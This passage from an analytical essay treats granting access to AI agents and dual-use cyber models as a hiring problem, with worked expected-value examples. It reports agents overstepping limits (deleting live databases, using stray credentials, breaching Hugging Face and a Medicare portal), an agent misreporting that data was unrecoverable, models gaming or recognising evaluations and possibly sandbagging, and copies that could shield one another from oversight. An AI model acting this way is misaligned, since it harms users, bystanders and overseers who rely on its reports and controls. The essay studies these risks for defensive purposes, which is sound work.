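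Companies usually base a person's access on their job, and some now give an agent the same permissions as the employee it works for. In *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (Kahn, 2026), John Flynn, Google DeepMind's vice president of security and privacy, argues that this doesn't work well because one agent may do tasks that belong to many different jobs. It might need a database for one task but should not have access to it a few minutes later. Least privilege still applies, but the organisation has to work out the right permissions for each task.

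### Checks before and after admission

Martin and Mercer divide security measures into those an organisation applies before it trusts someone and those it applies afterwards. Before hiring a person, an employer can check identity documents, criminal records and past jobs. None of these checks transfers directly to an AI system. The nearest thing to a CV is a model card, a document in which the developer describes what a model is for and how it scored on tests. But the developer wants to sell the model, so it has an incentive to describe the model favourably.

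Martin and Mercer suggest that a body such as Britain's AI Security Institute could keep records of wrongdoing by AI systems, as a kind of criminal record. They treat the place where a model was developed as a rough counterpart of a person's nationality, and its training data as a counterpart of the people someone associates with. These comparisons are looser than the one with a criminal record. An employer can ask a person about a suspicious friendship, but few buyers could inspect a model's training data even if the developer let them.

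After giving an employee access, an employer can watch for unusual behaviour and let colleagues report concerns in confidence. Martin and Mercer think similar measures would work for agents. Deterrence works less well on agents, because an employee who considers stealing could lose their salary, reputation and freedom, whereas nobody knows what it would mean to hold an AI system accountable. Martin and Mercer therefore aim deterrence at outsiders who might try to manipulate an agent. Currently, it is often unclear who should answer for harm an agent does.

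### What changes in the calculation

Wrongly rejecting a model deprives nobody of a salary or a chance to gain experience, so the usual harm to the candidate is absent. The organisation still loses G, the work the agent would have done, and its customers may lose too if that work would have served them.

Wrongly rejecting an AI agent is also much easier to correct than wrongly rejecting a job candidate. A good programmer whom a firm turns down may be unavailable a year later, but an AI model will usually still be on sale, perhaps at a lower price. The firm can also learn from other customers' experience with the same model, whereas an employer seldom gets such direct evidence about someone it turned down. This strengthens the case for waiting, although some firms must adopt the model before others can learn from them, and a firm that waits falls behind in learning how to use agents.

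The makeup of L is also different for agents. An organisation can end an agent's access in seconds and owes it no severance pay, so trying one and dismissing it costs little. Suppose that a good agent is worth $100,000 more to a firm than the alternative, and that trying a bad one and switching it off costs $2,000. If the agent can do no lasting damage, the bar is about 0.02, and the firm should try almost any agent. If a bad agent also has a 1% chance of doing $10 million of irreparable damage, L rises to $102,000 and the bar to about 0.50. Lasting damage accounts for $100,000 of that L, so the firm's decision depends mostly on what the agent can access.

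### Tests that a model may recognise

A developer can test an AI model thousands of times before anyone uses it. If the model would do something seriously wrong in one task out of 1,000, there is a 95% chance that 3,000 realistic tests will reveal it. Interviews can't give an employer comparable evidence about a person. Developers already use tests of models to decide whether people can use them. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the company added an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. The evaluation tests how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend.

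This advantage shrinks if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a flaw that would show up in one in 100 real tasks. If the model passes 1,000 tests that perfectly resemble real work, the chance that it has the flaw falls to about two in a million. If it detects nine in ten of the tests and behaves well in those, only the other 100 provide evidence, and the chance falls only to 1.9%. The developer can compensate by running ten times as many tests. If the model detects every test, the chance stays at 5% however many it passes.

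Models recognise some tests. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI systems, tested GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026. Apollo concluded, in a passage quoted in the newsletter Transformer, that the model recognised evaluations so often that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about its alignment either way. OpenAI reported still more signs that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, knew when it was being evaluated, according to passages from the November system card that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*.

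OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. Transformer also quotes OpenAI's admission that if the model secretly and deliberately underperformed on tests, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Checking whether an agent is too weak to do much damage therefore has the same problem as checking whether it is honest.

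A model may have learned to do well on tests in particular, even if it never recognises one. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that companies publish results on various alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. Similarly, a job candidate may have memorised answers to common interview questions. An interviewer can get around this by asking a new question, but a new question may reveal less about a model, which may have trained on thousands of variations.

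### One decision, many copies

A firm that hires 100 people makes 100 decisions, and its mistakes are at least partly independent, whereas a firm that runs 100 copies of a model makes only one decision. Suppose that each candidate has a 1% chance of being bad, and that every bad one causes a loss of $1 million.

| | 100 people chosen independently | 100 copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of bad insiders | 1 | 1 |
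| Chance that none is bad | 37% | 99% |
| Chance that all are bad | Practically zero | 1% |
| Expected loss | $1 million | $1 million |
| Chance of losing more than $5 million | About 0.05% | 1% |

The average loss is the same. The firm with the copies will usually lose nothing, but it has a 1% chance of losing $100 million at once. If that loss would bankrupt the firm, the averages no longer justify the decision, and the firm should set a higher standard for granting access to the copies than to the people.

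Copies also weaken safeguards that depend on independent judgement, such as the two-person rule. If there is a 1% chance that a model would approve a theft, the chance that two copies would both approve it is also 1%, compared with one in 10,000 for the two independently chosen employees in the earlier example. Martin and Mercer recommend using models from different suppliers to check each other. That should reduce the risk, though probably by less than a factor of 100, because different companies train their models on much of the same text. Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* reports a further concern from Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, that oversight fails if the AI system that should report a problem with another system protects that system instead.

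The table exaggerates the difference for some kinds of flaw. If a model makes a careless mistake in a random 1% of its tasks, its copies will make their mistakes at different times, much as people do. Errors coincide when they have a common cause, such as the same misleading document or the same pressure to finish a task. Agents can also act together, whereas hundreds of human employees would be very unlikely to all join the same scheme. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents gained access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how they were being graded.

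Because copies of a model are so similar, a trial of one is evidence about the rest. If one of 100 copies fails during a restricted trial, the firm can stop before it runs the others, whereas learning as much about 100 employees would take 100 trials. Testing also costs little per copy. A $500,000 evaluation costs $500 for each of 1,000 copies, about as much as a few hours of interviews for each new employee. A firm that plans to run many copies should therefore examine the model far more thoroughly than it would a recruit, and start with only a few copies.

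### Three incidents

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from the software company Replit. The agent could change the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin had told it to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted the database. By his account, it then reported that the data could not be restored. He tried anyway and succeeded. Replit's chief executive apologised and promised to keep the databases that agents use during development separate from live ones.

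Lemkin lost some time and a good deal of confidence in the product, but he might have lost the data too if he had believed the agent. An employee who breaks something can also be wrong about whether it can be repaired. In both cases, the organisation should have someone or something else assess the damage.

The second case concerns PocketOS, an American start-up that makes software for running car rental businesses. In April 2026 it was using an AI agent in Cursor, a programming tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Botcrawl, the agent had a login problem on a test system, searched through files unrelated to its task, and found a digital key to the company's account at Railway, the firm that stored its data. The agent used the key and deleted the wrong storage volume. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote that the live database and the backups stored with it disappeared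 in nine seconds. When he asked the agent to explain, it listed the safety rules it had broken.

Railway at first thought the data was gone, but then restored it, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. The disruption still lasted over 30 hours, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports, and some of the rental firms could hardly do business.

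PocketOS had not meant to let the agent delete its live database, but the agent could do so because a file it could open contained a powerful key. An organisation that estimates L only from the permissions it deliberately granted will therefore underestimate it. The estimate should include everything an agent could reach by using those permissions.

The first two cases mainly harmed the agent's own users and their customers, but the third harmed a bystander. On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending on the internet. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare. According to OpenAI's later description, quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent had no account or password but read parts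 of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or deleted anything.

The agent had been given access to the internet but not to the portal. According to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026), OpenAI said the agent was an internal model in training, without the safeguards of the company's public products. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for how it had handled the response.

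No data needed to be restored, but the response took months. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. On September 10, OpenAI emailed Services Australia at an inbox for public tips, where nobody noticed the message until the next day. The government then set up a taskforce and a review. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised both the delay and how OpenAI sent the notice.

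These cases show that being able to revoke access at once gives an organisation little protection. Nobody could have stopped the PocketOS agent in nine seconds. In Australia there was time to act, but OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to discover the problem. The Medicare case also resembles Baylor's treatment of Duntsch, because OpenAI decided what the agent could do while others bore much of the risk.

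### How representative the known incidents are

By June 2026, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 incidents in which agents took steps clearly against a user's intention. METR, a research organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI systems, began the list for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR scores each incident for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task. Twenty-five incidents involved both, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look.

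We cannot turn these numbers into rates. Eighteen incidents came from METR's own tests of what models can do. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in those tests and kept the most interesting. Another 24 incidents came from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's descriptions of its own models. Anthropic's large share probably reflects how much it publishes, and is poor evidence that its models behave worse than others. Companies shared the last two incidents anonymously. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

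In that version of the list, no agent had effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case. This is somewhat reassuring, but an agent that successfully hid its actions would probably not have been listed.

Kahn reports that Google DeepMind reviewed about a million tasks done by coding agents. It found that most of the events its system flagged happened because an agent misunderstood an instruction or was overeager to achieve the user's goal.

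This fits the PocketOS case, and it suggests that organisations should expect many more mistakes than betrayals. But a single event can cause most of the harm. If 99 flagged events cost $1,000 each and one costs $10 million, that one accounts for 99% of the loss. The most dangerous behaviour may also go unflagged if it is rare or looks like ordinary work. And a million tasks is a small sample for very rare disasters. If agents do 100 million tasks a year, a disaster that happens once in two million tasks will happen about 50 times a year, but a review of one million tasks has a 61% chance of containing none.

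In some incidents it is hard to say whether the agent meant to do anything wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems while taking tests of their hacking skills. The instructions in each test said that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. A model that believed the instructions would have done harm without meaning to. It would be harder to call the harm unintended if the model had begun to notice that the systems were real.

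Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It later learned that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained the fourth. A broader search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe. Agents leave unusually good evidence, since few employers could search everything a worker had done. Even so, the fourth case dated from January and was not found until August.

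An agent that breaks into a company's system does the same harm whatever its intent, as Duntsch did to his patients. Intent matters more when the developer decides what to fix. If a misconfiguration caused the incident, the developer can correct the test. But if the model would have carried on after realising that the system was real, the developer has to change the model, because the same problem could reappear wherever it is used.

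### Low risk because of limited ability

In August 2026 Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) on the dangers posed by its own models. One part considers whether a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe when people rely on it for important work. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the document, points out that Anthropic had raised this risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's report starts from the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things without anyone noticing. It lists as a limitation that these abilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes.

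Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to make the models trustworthy. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it is more a check of the company's reasoning than an independent investigation of its models.

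A bank may feel safe about a new clerk because the clerk doesn't know how to open the vault. That is a good reason until the clerk learns the combination, but it isn't evidence that the clerk is honest.

Limited ability keeps the bar low by keeping L low, and it doesn't change q, the probability that the candidate is good. Suppose a good agent is worth $100,000 to a firm and a bad one has a 1% chance of doing $1 million of damage. L is then $10,000 and the bar is 0.09, so a firm that is 90% sure of the agent can admit it. Suppose the firm then replaces it with a more capable model that has the same permissions. A good one is worth $500,000, but a bad one has a 10% chance of doing $100 million of damage, because it can find weaknesses that its predecessor could not. L is now $10 million and the bar is 0.95. If the firm is still 90% sure of the agent, it should turn it away, even though a good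 one would be worth five times as much as before.

AI models are quickly becoming capable of more damage. OpenAI classifies GPT-6 Astra at its "Critical" level for hacking. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers AI that speeds up AI research, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A firm that approved an agent because it could do little damage should therefore reconsider the approval and the agent's permissions whenever the model improves.

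### The case for broad access

Restricting an agent's access can cost more than it saves. Suppose an agent with broad access to a firm's systems saves 20 employees five hours a week each. At $60 an hour, that is worth $312,000 a year. If narrow access would save only a third as much, the restrictions cost the firm $208,000 a year. The firm is then better off granting broad access if doing so adds less than a 2% annual chance of a $10 million loss.

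The alternative to an agent is usually a person with the same access, who could also delete a database. A firm should therefore count only the harm an agent would do beyond what that person would have done. If tired engineers destroy a database once in 50 years of work, it would be a mistake to reject an agent that does so once in 100. The comparison must also allow for the many copies of an agent, which may all make the same mistake at around the same time.

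A common compromise lets the agent do the work but requires a person to approve each action. This becomes impractical when agents work fast. If an agent takes 1,000 actions in a day, checking each one for 30 seconds takes more than eight hours, and the firm has saved nobody any time. After a few hundred harmless requests, most people start approving them without reading them.

An organisation can sometimes prevent more harm by having an AI agent ask for approval less often. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day, and a reviewer who has stopped reading them catches 10% of the harmful ones. Now suppose the firm requires approval only for the ten riskiest actions each day, which include 80% of the harmful ones. A reviewer who reads those ten carefully needs about five minutes and catches 90% of the harmful actions among them. This raises the share of all harmful actions caught from 10% to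 72%, and the agent does 95% of its work without asking.

This depends on the firm knowing which actions are risky, and the PocketOS case shows why it should not be too confident that it does. A request to fix a login problem in a test system would have looked harmless, but deleting a storage volume would not. The firm should therefore judge each action by what it could destroy, however minor the task it belongs to.

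Some precautions work without requiring approval or narrowing access. Railway already delayed some deletions by 48 hours, and it extended the policy after the PocketOS incident. Under such a delay, an agent can delete data freely, and the owner has two days to object. Delays and separate backups reduce how trustworthy an agent must be before it is given access, and they hardly slow a good agent down. They are much less useful against leaks, so a reviewer's limited time is better spent checking what an agent sends out than what it deletes.

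## Giving people access to powerful AI models

AI companies also decide which customers can use their models. A model that finds security flaws in software can help a hospital repair its network or help a criminal break into it. One that explains viruses in depth can help a vaccine researcher or someone who wants to start an epidemic. A company makes a bad admission if it gives the model to the criminal, and a wrongful rejection if it refuses the hospital or the researcher.

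A company can't avoid the problem by judging requests instead of people, because attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a request for a Mac program that bypasses password prompts and decrypts a browser's cookies. A thief could use it to take over people's accounts, and a security tester could use it to check whether an employer's laptops are safe. OpenAI's ordinary model refused the request, while a version for approved specialists agreed.

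### Two programmes for security work

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI relaxed some safeguards for security specialists they had vetted. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had three tiers of access, and OpenAI's Daybreak programme had two.

| Tier | Who may apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws |
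| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack code |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised high-risk tests of critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking fixes |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised tests, research on new flaws |

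An individual who applies to Anthropic needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. The checks get stricter with each tier. For Red Team Access, an organisation must state that it runs background checks and show that it does red-team work. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation, for example, needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the top tier.

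Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days for the lowest tier and two weeks for the middle tier, though high demand has slowed middle-tier decisions. Rejected applicants keep access to the ordinary models and can reapply after seven days. The chance to reapply helps honest people who sent the wrong documents, but it also gives infiltrators another try.

OpenAI considers who the applicant is, what they want to do, how risky it is and how much they could strengthen cybersecurity in general. Signing a contract isn't enough to get approval. Daybreak Blue loosens the safeguards on some of OpenAI's models but not on GPT-6.2 Astra, for which a customer needs Daybreak Red. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, requires a separate approval on top of Daybreak Red. How much a customer has to prove therefore depends on both the strength of the model and the work they want to do.

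Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its rules, and it normally requires members to let it keep their data so it can look for misuse. OpenAI's terms, as of August 2026, allowed it to suspend or end access without a refund and required customers to cover other people's claims if someone used their credentials in breach of the terms.

Neither company's programme page gives the number of applicants it has approved, refused or refused by mistake. In April, TestingCatalog's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for GPT-5.4-Cyber* reported that OpenAI was expanding an earlier version of its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Calculating an approval rate would also require the number of applicants.

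OpenAI has published a related figure, the share of advanced security requests that its models complete. In August, its general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with ordinary access and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%. OpenAI compiled the requests for an internal test, so these figures don't measure how often real defenders are refused, but they suggest that, for the most advanced work, a tester who deserves Red and gets only Blue is hardly better off than one with no approval.

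### Why use tiers

A developer that offers access in tiers can set a separate bar for each tier, as an employer does when it gives new employees access in stages. Suppose that basic security access is worth $50,000 if the applicant is good and causes $100,000 of additional harm if the applicant is bad, and that advanced access adds another $50,000 of benefit and another $4.95 million of harm. The chance that the applicant is good must then be at least 67% for basic access and 99% for advanced access, so an applicant with a 90% chance should get only basic access.

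If the company could only grant or refuse all access, the bar would be 0.98, and the same applicant would get nothing. Most wrongful rejections therefore do less harm in a tiered system, because the person still gets some of the help they need. Anthropic also advises customers to tier access within their own organisations, which amounts to the principle of least privilege. Staff who carry out attacks as tests or research methods of attack should get red-team access. The rest of the security team, along with developers and others who do security-related work, should get basic access, and everyone else should get no special access.

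The boundaries between tiers are less clear than the arithmetic implies. Anthropic's lowest tier includes confirming that a flaw is real, which usually means showing that an attack on it works. A patient attacker could therefore get a lot of help without applying for the second tier.

### Refusing a defender

Spolsky's third premise, that rejecting a good candidate does little harm and can be corrected, is much weaker here than in hiring. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Hugging Face wanted to use AI models to analyse the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that this required sending the models large volumes of real attack commands. The companies hosting the models blocked the requests because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then did the analysis on its own computers with GLM-5.2,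 an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) from the Chinese company Z.ai.

The default safeguards hindered Hugging Face; nobody had rejected an application from it. Applying for special access during the attack would probably not have helped much, because even a decision within two days, which is quick for a hiring department, is very slow for someone with an intruder in the network. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model checked and ready before they need it. Advance approval from Anthropic or OpenAI would serve the same purpose if the safeguards then allowed the work, but Anthropic warns that approved users may still meet some refusals.

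Other defenders had the same problem as Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many were getting high refusal rates from the leading models.

Refusing a defender may leave a flaw open, and if a thief copies the data behind it, approving the defender a week later doesn't undo the theft. G can therefore include irreversible losses, as L can. Suppose a defender with the model would close a flaw that otherwise has a 2% chance of leading to a $20 million theft. G is then $400,000, even if the defender pays only $200 a month for the model. A company that counts only the lost subscription will set its bar for access far too high.

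However, finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they receive the fix. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment at the research group Epoch AI that used GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, to study security fixes for the Firefox browser. Firefox's maker, Mozilla, had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users. The model worked backwards from the fixes to the flaws and built attacks on six Firefox releases, using about $1,000 of computing for each. Anyone who merely loaded the attacker's web page could have lost files and saved passwords. More defenders with better models will find more flaws, but if the fixes take weeks to reach users, some of that work will help attackers first.

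Defenders also find it harder than attackers to use AI freely. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, the journalist Alexander Martin (2026) reports this warning from Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who expects attacks to grow while automated defences catch up. A bank can't let an experimental agent rewrite its payment system overnight, whereas a criminal has little to lose if an attack fails. This lowers G for some defenders, but barely for a team like Hugging Face's, which knew exactly what it wanted the model to do.

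### What a refused attacker does next

L includes only the extra harm an attacker would do because of access. Suppose an attacker with a company's model would do $10 million of damage, and a good user would gain $500,000. If the attacker could do no damage if refused access, the bar would be 0.95. If the attacker would instead do $8 million of damage with some other model, L is $2 million and the bar falls to 0.80.

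The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, estimated a lag of four to seven months for two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025.

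Refusing an attacker the newest closed model mostly delays the harm, but half a year is long enough to fix a lot of software. How much the delay helps depends on how well defenders use it. Some commentators therefore go too far when they conclude that restricting closed models is pointless. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, made this case in June about Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at hacking. Keeping a year-old model from defenders, however, protects hardly anybody, because by then an attacker can probably download something as good.

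In November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency thought the attacks had become cheaper largely because attackers could combine widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell access to hosted models, including to people the model's owner might refuse. The attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness, and the NCSC thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

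For attacks like these, L for the newest restricted model is probably small, because the attackers were managing without it. But if some attackers pay resellers for hosted models when they could download others free, the hosted ones must offer some advantage, so restrictions probably do hinder those attackers a little. Resale also gets around the company's screening, which checks the customer but not whoever buys access from the customer. The company is unlikely to notice this unless it monitors how people use the model.

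Refused defenders can switch models too, as Hugging Face did. In the example above, if a refused defender could get 80% of the benefit elsewhere, G would fall to $100,000 and the bar would rise back to 0.95. Substitution therefore lowers the bar only if attackers switch more easily than defenders. If both groups switch equally easily, the bar stays the same, but the decision matters less and an expensive screen becomes harder to justify.

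Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, gives reasons to think that attackers can switch to open models more easily than defenders. Attackers can remove the safety training from an open model and train it further for hacking, and they are unlikely to rely on a closed model whose owner watches for abuse and blocks it. Defenders may need a lawyer's approval and suitable computers before they can run an unfamiliar model. Hugging Face managed to switch during an emergency, but it specialises in open models, so most hospitals would presumably find switching harder.

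The companies have widened access over time, which a falling L would justify. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that in April only about 40 organisations were getting Mythos Preview, the first version. By December an independent researcher with a paid subscription and a passport could apply to Anthropic for a tier that included the latest Mythos. The companies also earn more when they admit more customers, so the trend doesn't prove that they made this calculation.

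### Releasing the weights

A company that runs a model as a service can monitor how customers use it and cut them off. If it publishes the weights instead, it gives everyone access at once, without screening, and can never withdraw it. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* quotes AISI as calling this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

The company can still train the model to refuse harmful requests before it publishes the weights, but it can't enforce the refusals afterwards. Some models refuse few harmful requests even as released. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking or in biology with both good and harmful uses. CAISI, a US government centre, found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology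 questions than the American models it was compared with.

If a company releases a model without screening users, the expected benefit across all users has to exceed the expected harm. Suppose a million people download a model and gain $1,000 each, for a total of $1 billion. If 100 of them are attackers who each do $5 million more damage than they would have without the model, the harm is $500 million and the release is worthwhile. Now add a 1% chance that one of the attackers uses the model to start an epidemic costing $100 billion. The expected harm rises to $1.5 billion, and the company should not release the weights. Very few users are attackers in either case, so showing that most users are honest is not enough to justify release.

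A software maker can often fix a flaw within days, while a new vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute. A model can therefore be unfit to release because of the biological information it can provide, even if its hacking abilities would be acceptable.

A company that holds back a model's weights today can publish them next year, but it can't take back weights it has already published. Waiting therefore has option value, as long as someone is learning about the risks in the meantime. Much of that value disappears once a rival publishes an equally capable model, because attackers then have one anyway. The first release at a new level of ability is the decision that can't be undone, and later releases add much less benefit or harm.

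### The case for openness

Supporters of open models argue that they spread defence more widely than any company's approval programme can. In Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, says attackers already use agents without guardrails, so defenders everywhere, not only at the biggest companies, need the same abilities. *When guardrails go wrong*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that in the Hugging Face incident a closed model carried out the attack, other closed models refused to help, and an open model assisted the defence.

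The incident is a good argument against clumsy safeguards but weaker evidence for releasing weights. A hosted model that recognised Hugging Face as a defender would have worked just as well, except for privacy. With its own copy, Hugging Face could keep the attack data and stolen credentials on its own computers. AISI also lists privacy as a benefit of open weights, along with lower costs, the freedom to adapt a model, and protection from a supplier changing it or shutting it down.

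Independent researchers benefit too. For the Firefox experiment, Ament and colleagues needed a model that would write working attacks. OpenAI's ordinary model almost always refused to do this in the company's own August test. Saxe also argues that it is very risky for American companies to abandon the market for advanced open-weight models. He thinks defenders start with advantages because they far outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their own software before releasing it. He wants companies to make their closed models widely available as well, with monitoring and a fast response to abuse.

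### The case for restriction

Anthropic argues that restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders valuable time. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that trusted defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. About five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks by itself, and that simple tricks usually bypassed its safeguards. They think its release significantly increased what malicious people can do, though they accept that it also helps defenders.

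The 10,000 flaws are the best evidence that a head start is useful. But the figure counts flaws found, and the benefit depends on how many were fixed before GLM-5.3 came out. It also doesn't show how many more flaws organisations would have found if Anthropic had given access to a thousand of them instead of about 40.

People also disagree about how much harm an early release would have done. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his argument from early autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if the weights of Mythos had got out in April. He expected more attacks, but thought they would speed up existing trouble rather than cause a new kind of disaster. Many serious flaws then came to light in October. He largely stands by his view, but he is nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" is the right word. He points out that finding a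 flaw is only one of several steps in an attack. An attacker with the Firefox method, for instance, still has to get people to visit the web page.

Both sides have a commercial interest, since Hugging Face hosts open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones that compete with Z.ai's. Their arguments still deserve consideration, but these interests are a reason to prefer measurements by Epoch AI and the two governments where they exist.

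### Who should decide?

Delangue also praised open models for letting his company work "without asking anyone's permission". His remark reflects a serious objection, that a few private companies now decide which of the world's defenders to trust. Both Anthropic and OpenAI reserve the right to end access at their own discretion. An October version of Anthropic's programme page listed reasons an organisation might not qualify, including its legal environment, the chance that somebody could force it to hand over its access, and a customer base made up mainly of armies, intelligence services or police. An honest security team at a foreign bank could fail those criteria because of its country's laws. The risk may be real, but refusing the bank would also harm its customers, who had no part in the application.

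Supporters of these programmes can reply that somebody has to decide who gets access, and that the company running the model is well placed to do so because it can see misuse and stop it at once. Anthropic says it aims to get these abilities to defenders as widely as it responsibly can. It publishes its criteria and shares the most dangerous decisions with the US government. An applicant rejected by one company can try the other or download an open model.

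This is a fair answer to the claim that companies should not be choosing at all, but it is less convincing on whether they choose well. Applying to a second company doesn't help someone who lacks a document both companies require, and the American government's involvement does little to reassure a defender in a country that government distrusts. The companies also have lopsided incentives, like reviewers who fear blame. Newspapers will name the company if an approved customer attacks a hospital, but hardly anyone will connect an attack to the company's refusal of a researcher who would have found the flaw behind it.

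Anthropic and OpenAI could answer much of this by publishing how many people apply, how many they refuse in each tier and why, and by letting an outside body re-examine a random sample of the refusals. Even the share of refused applicants who succeed on a second try would help. That figure would leave out everyone who gave up after the first refusal, but the companies should already have the data for it.
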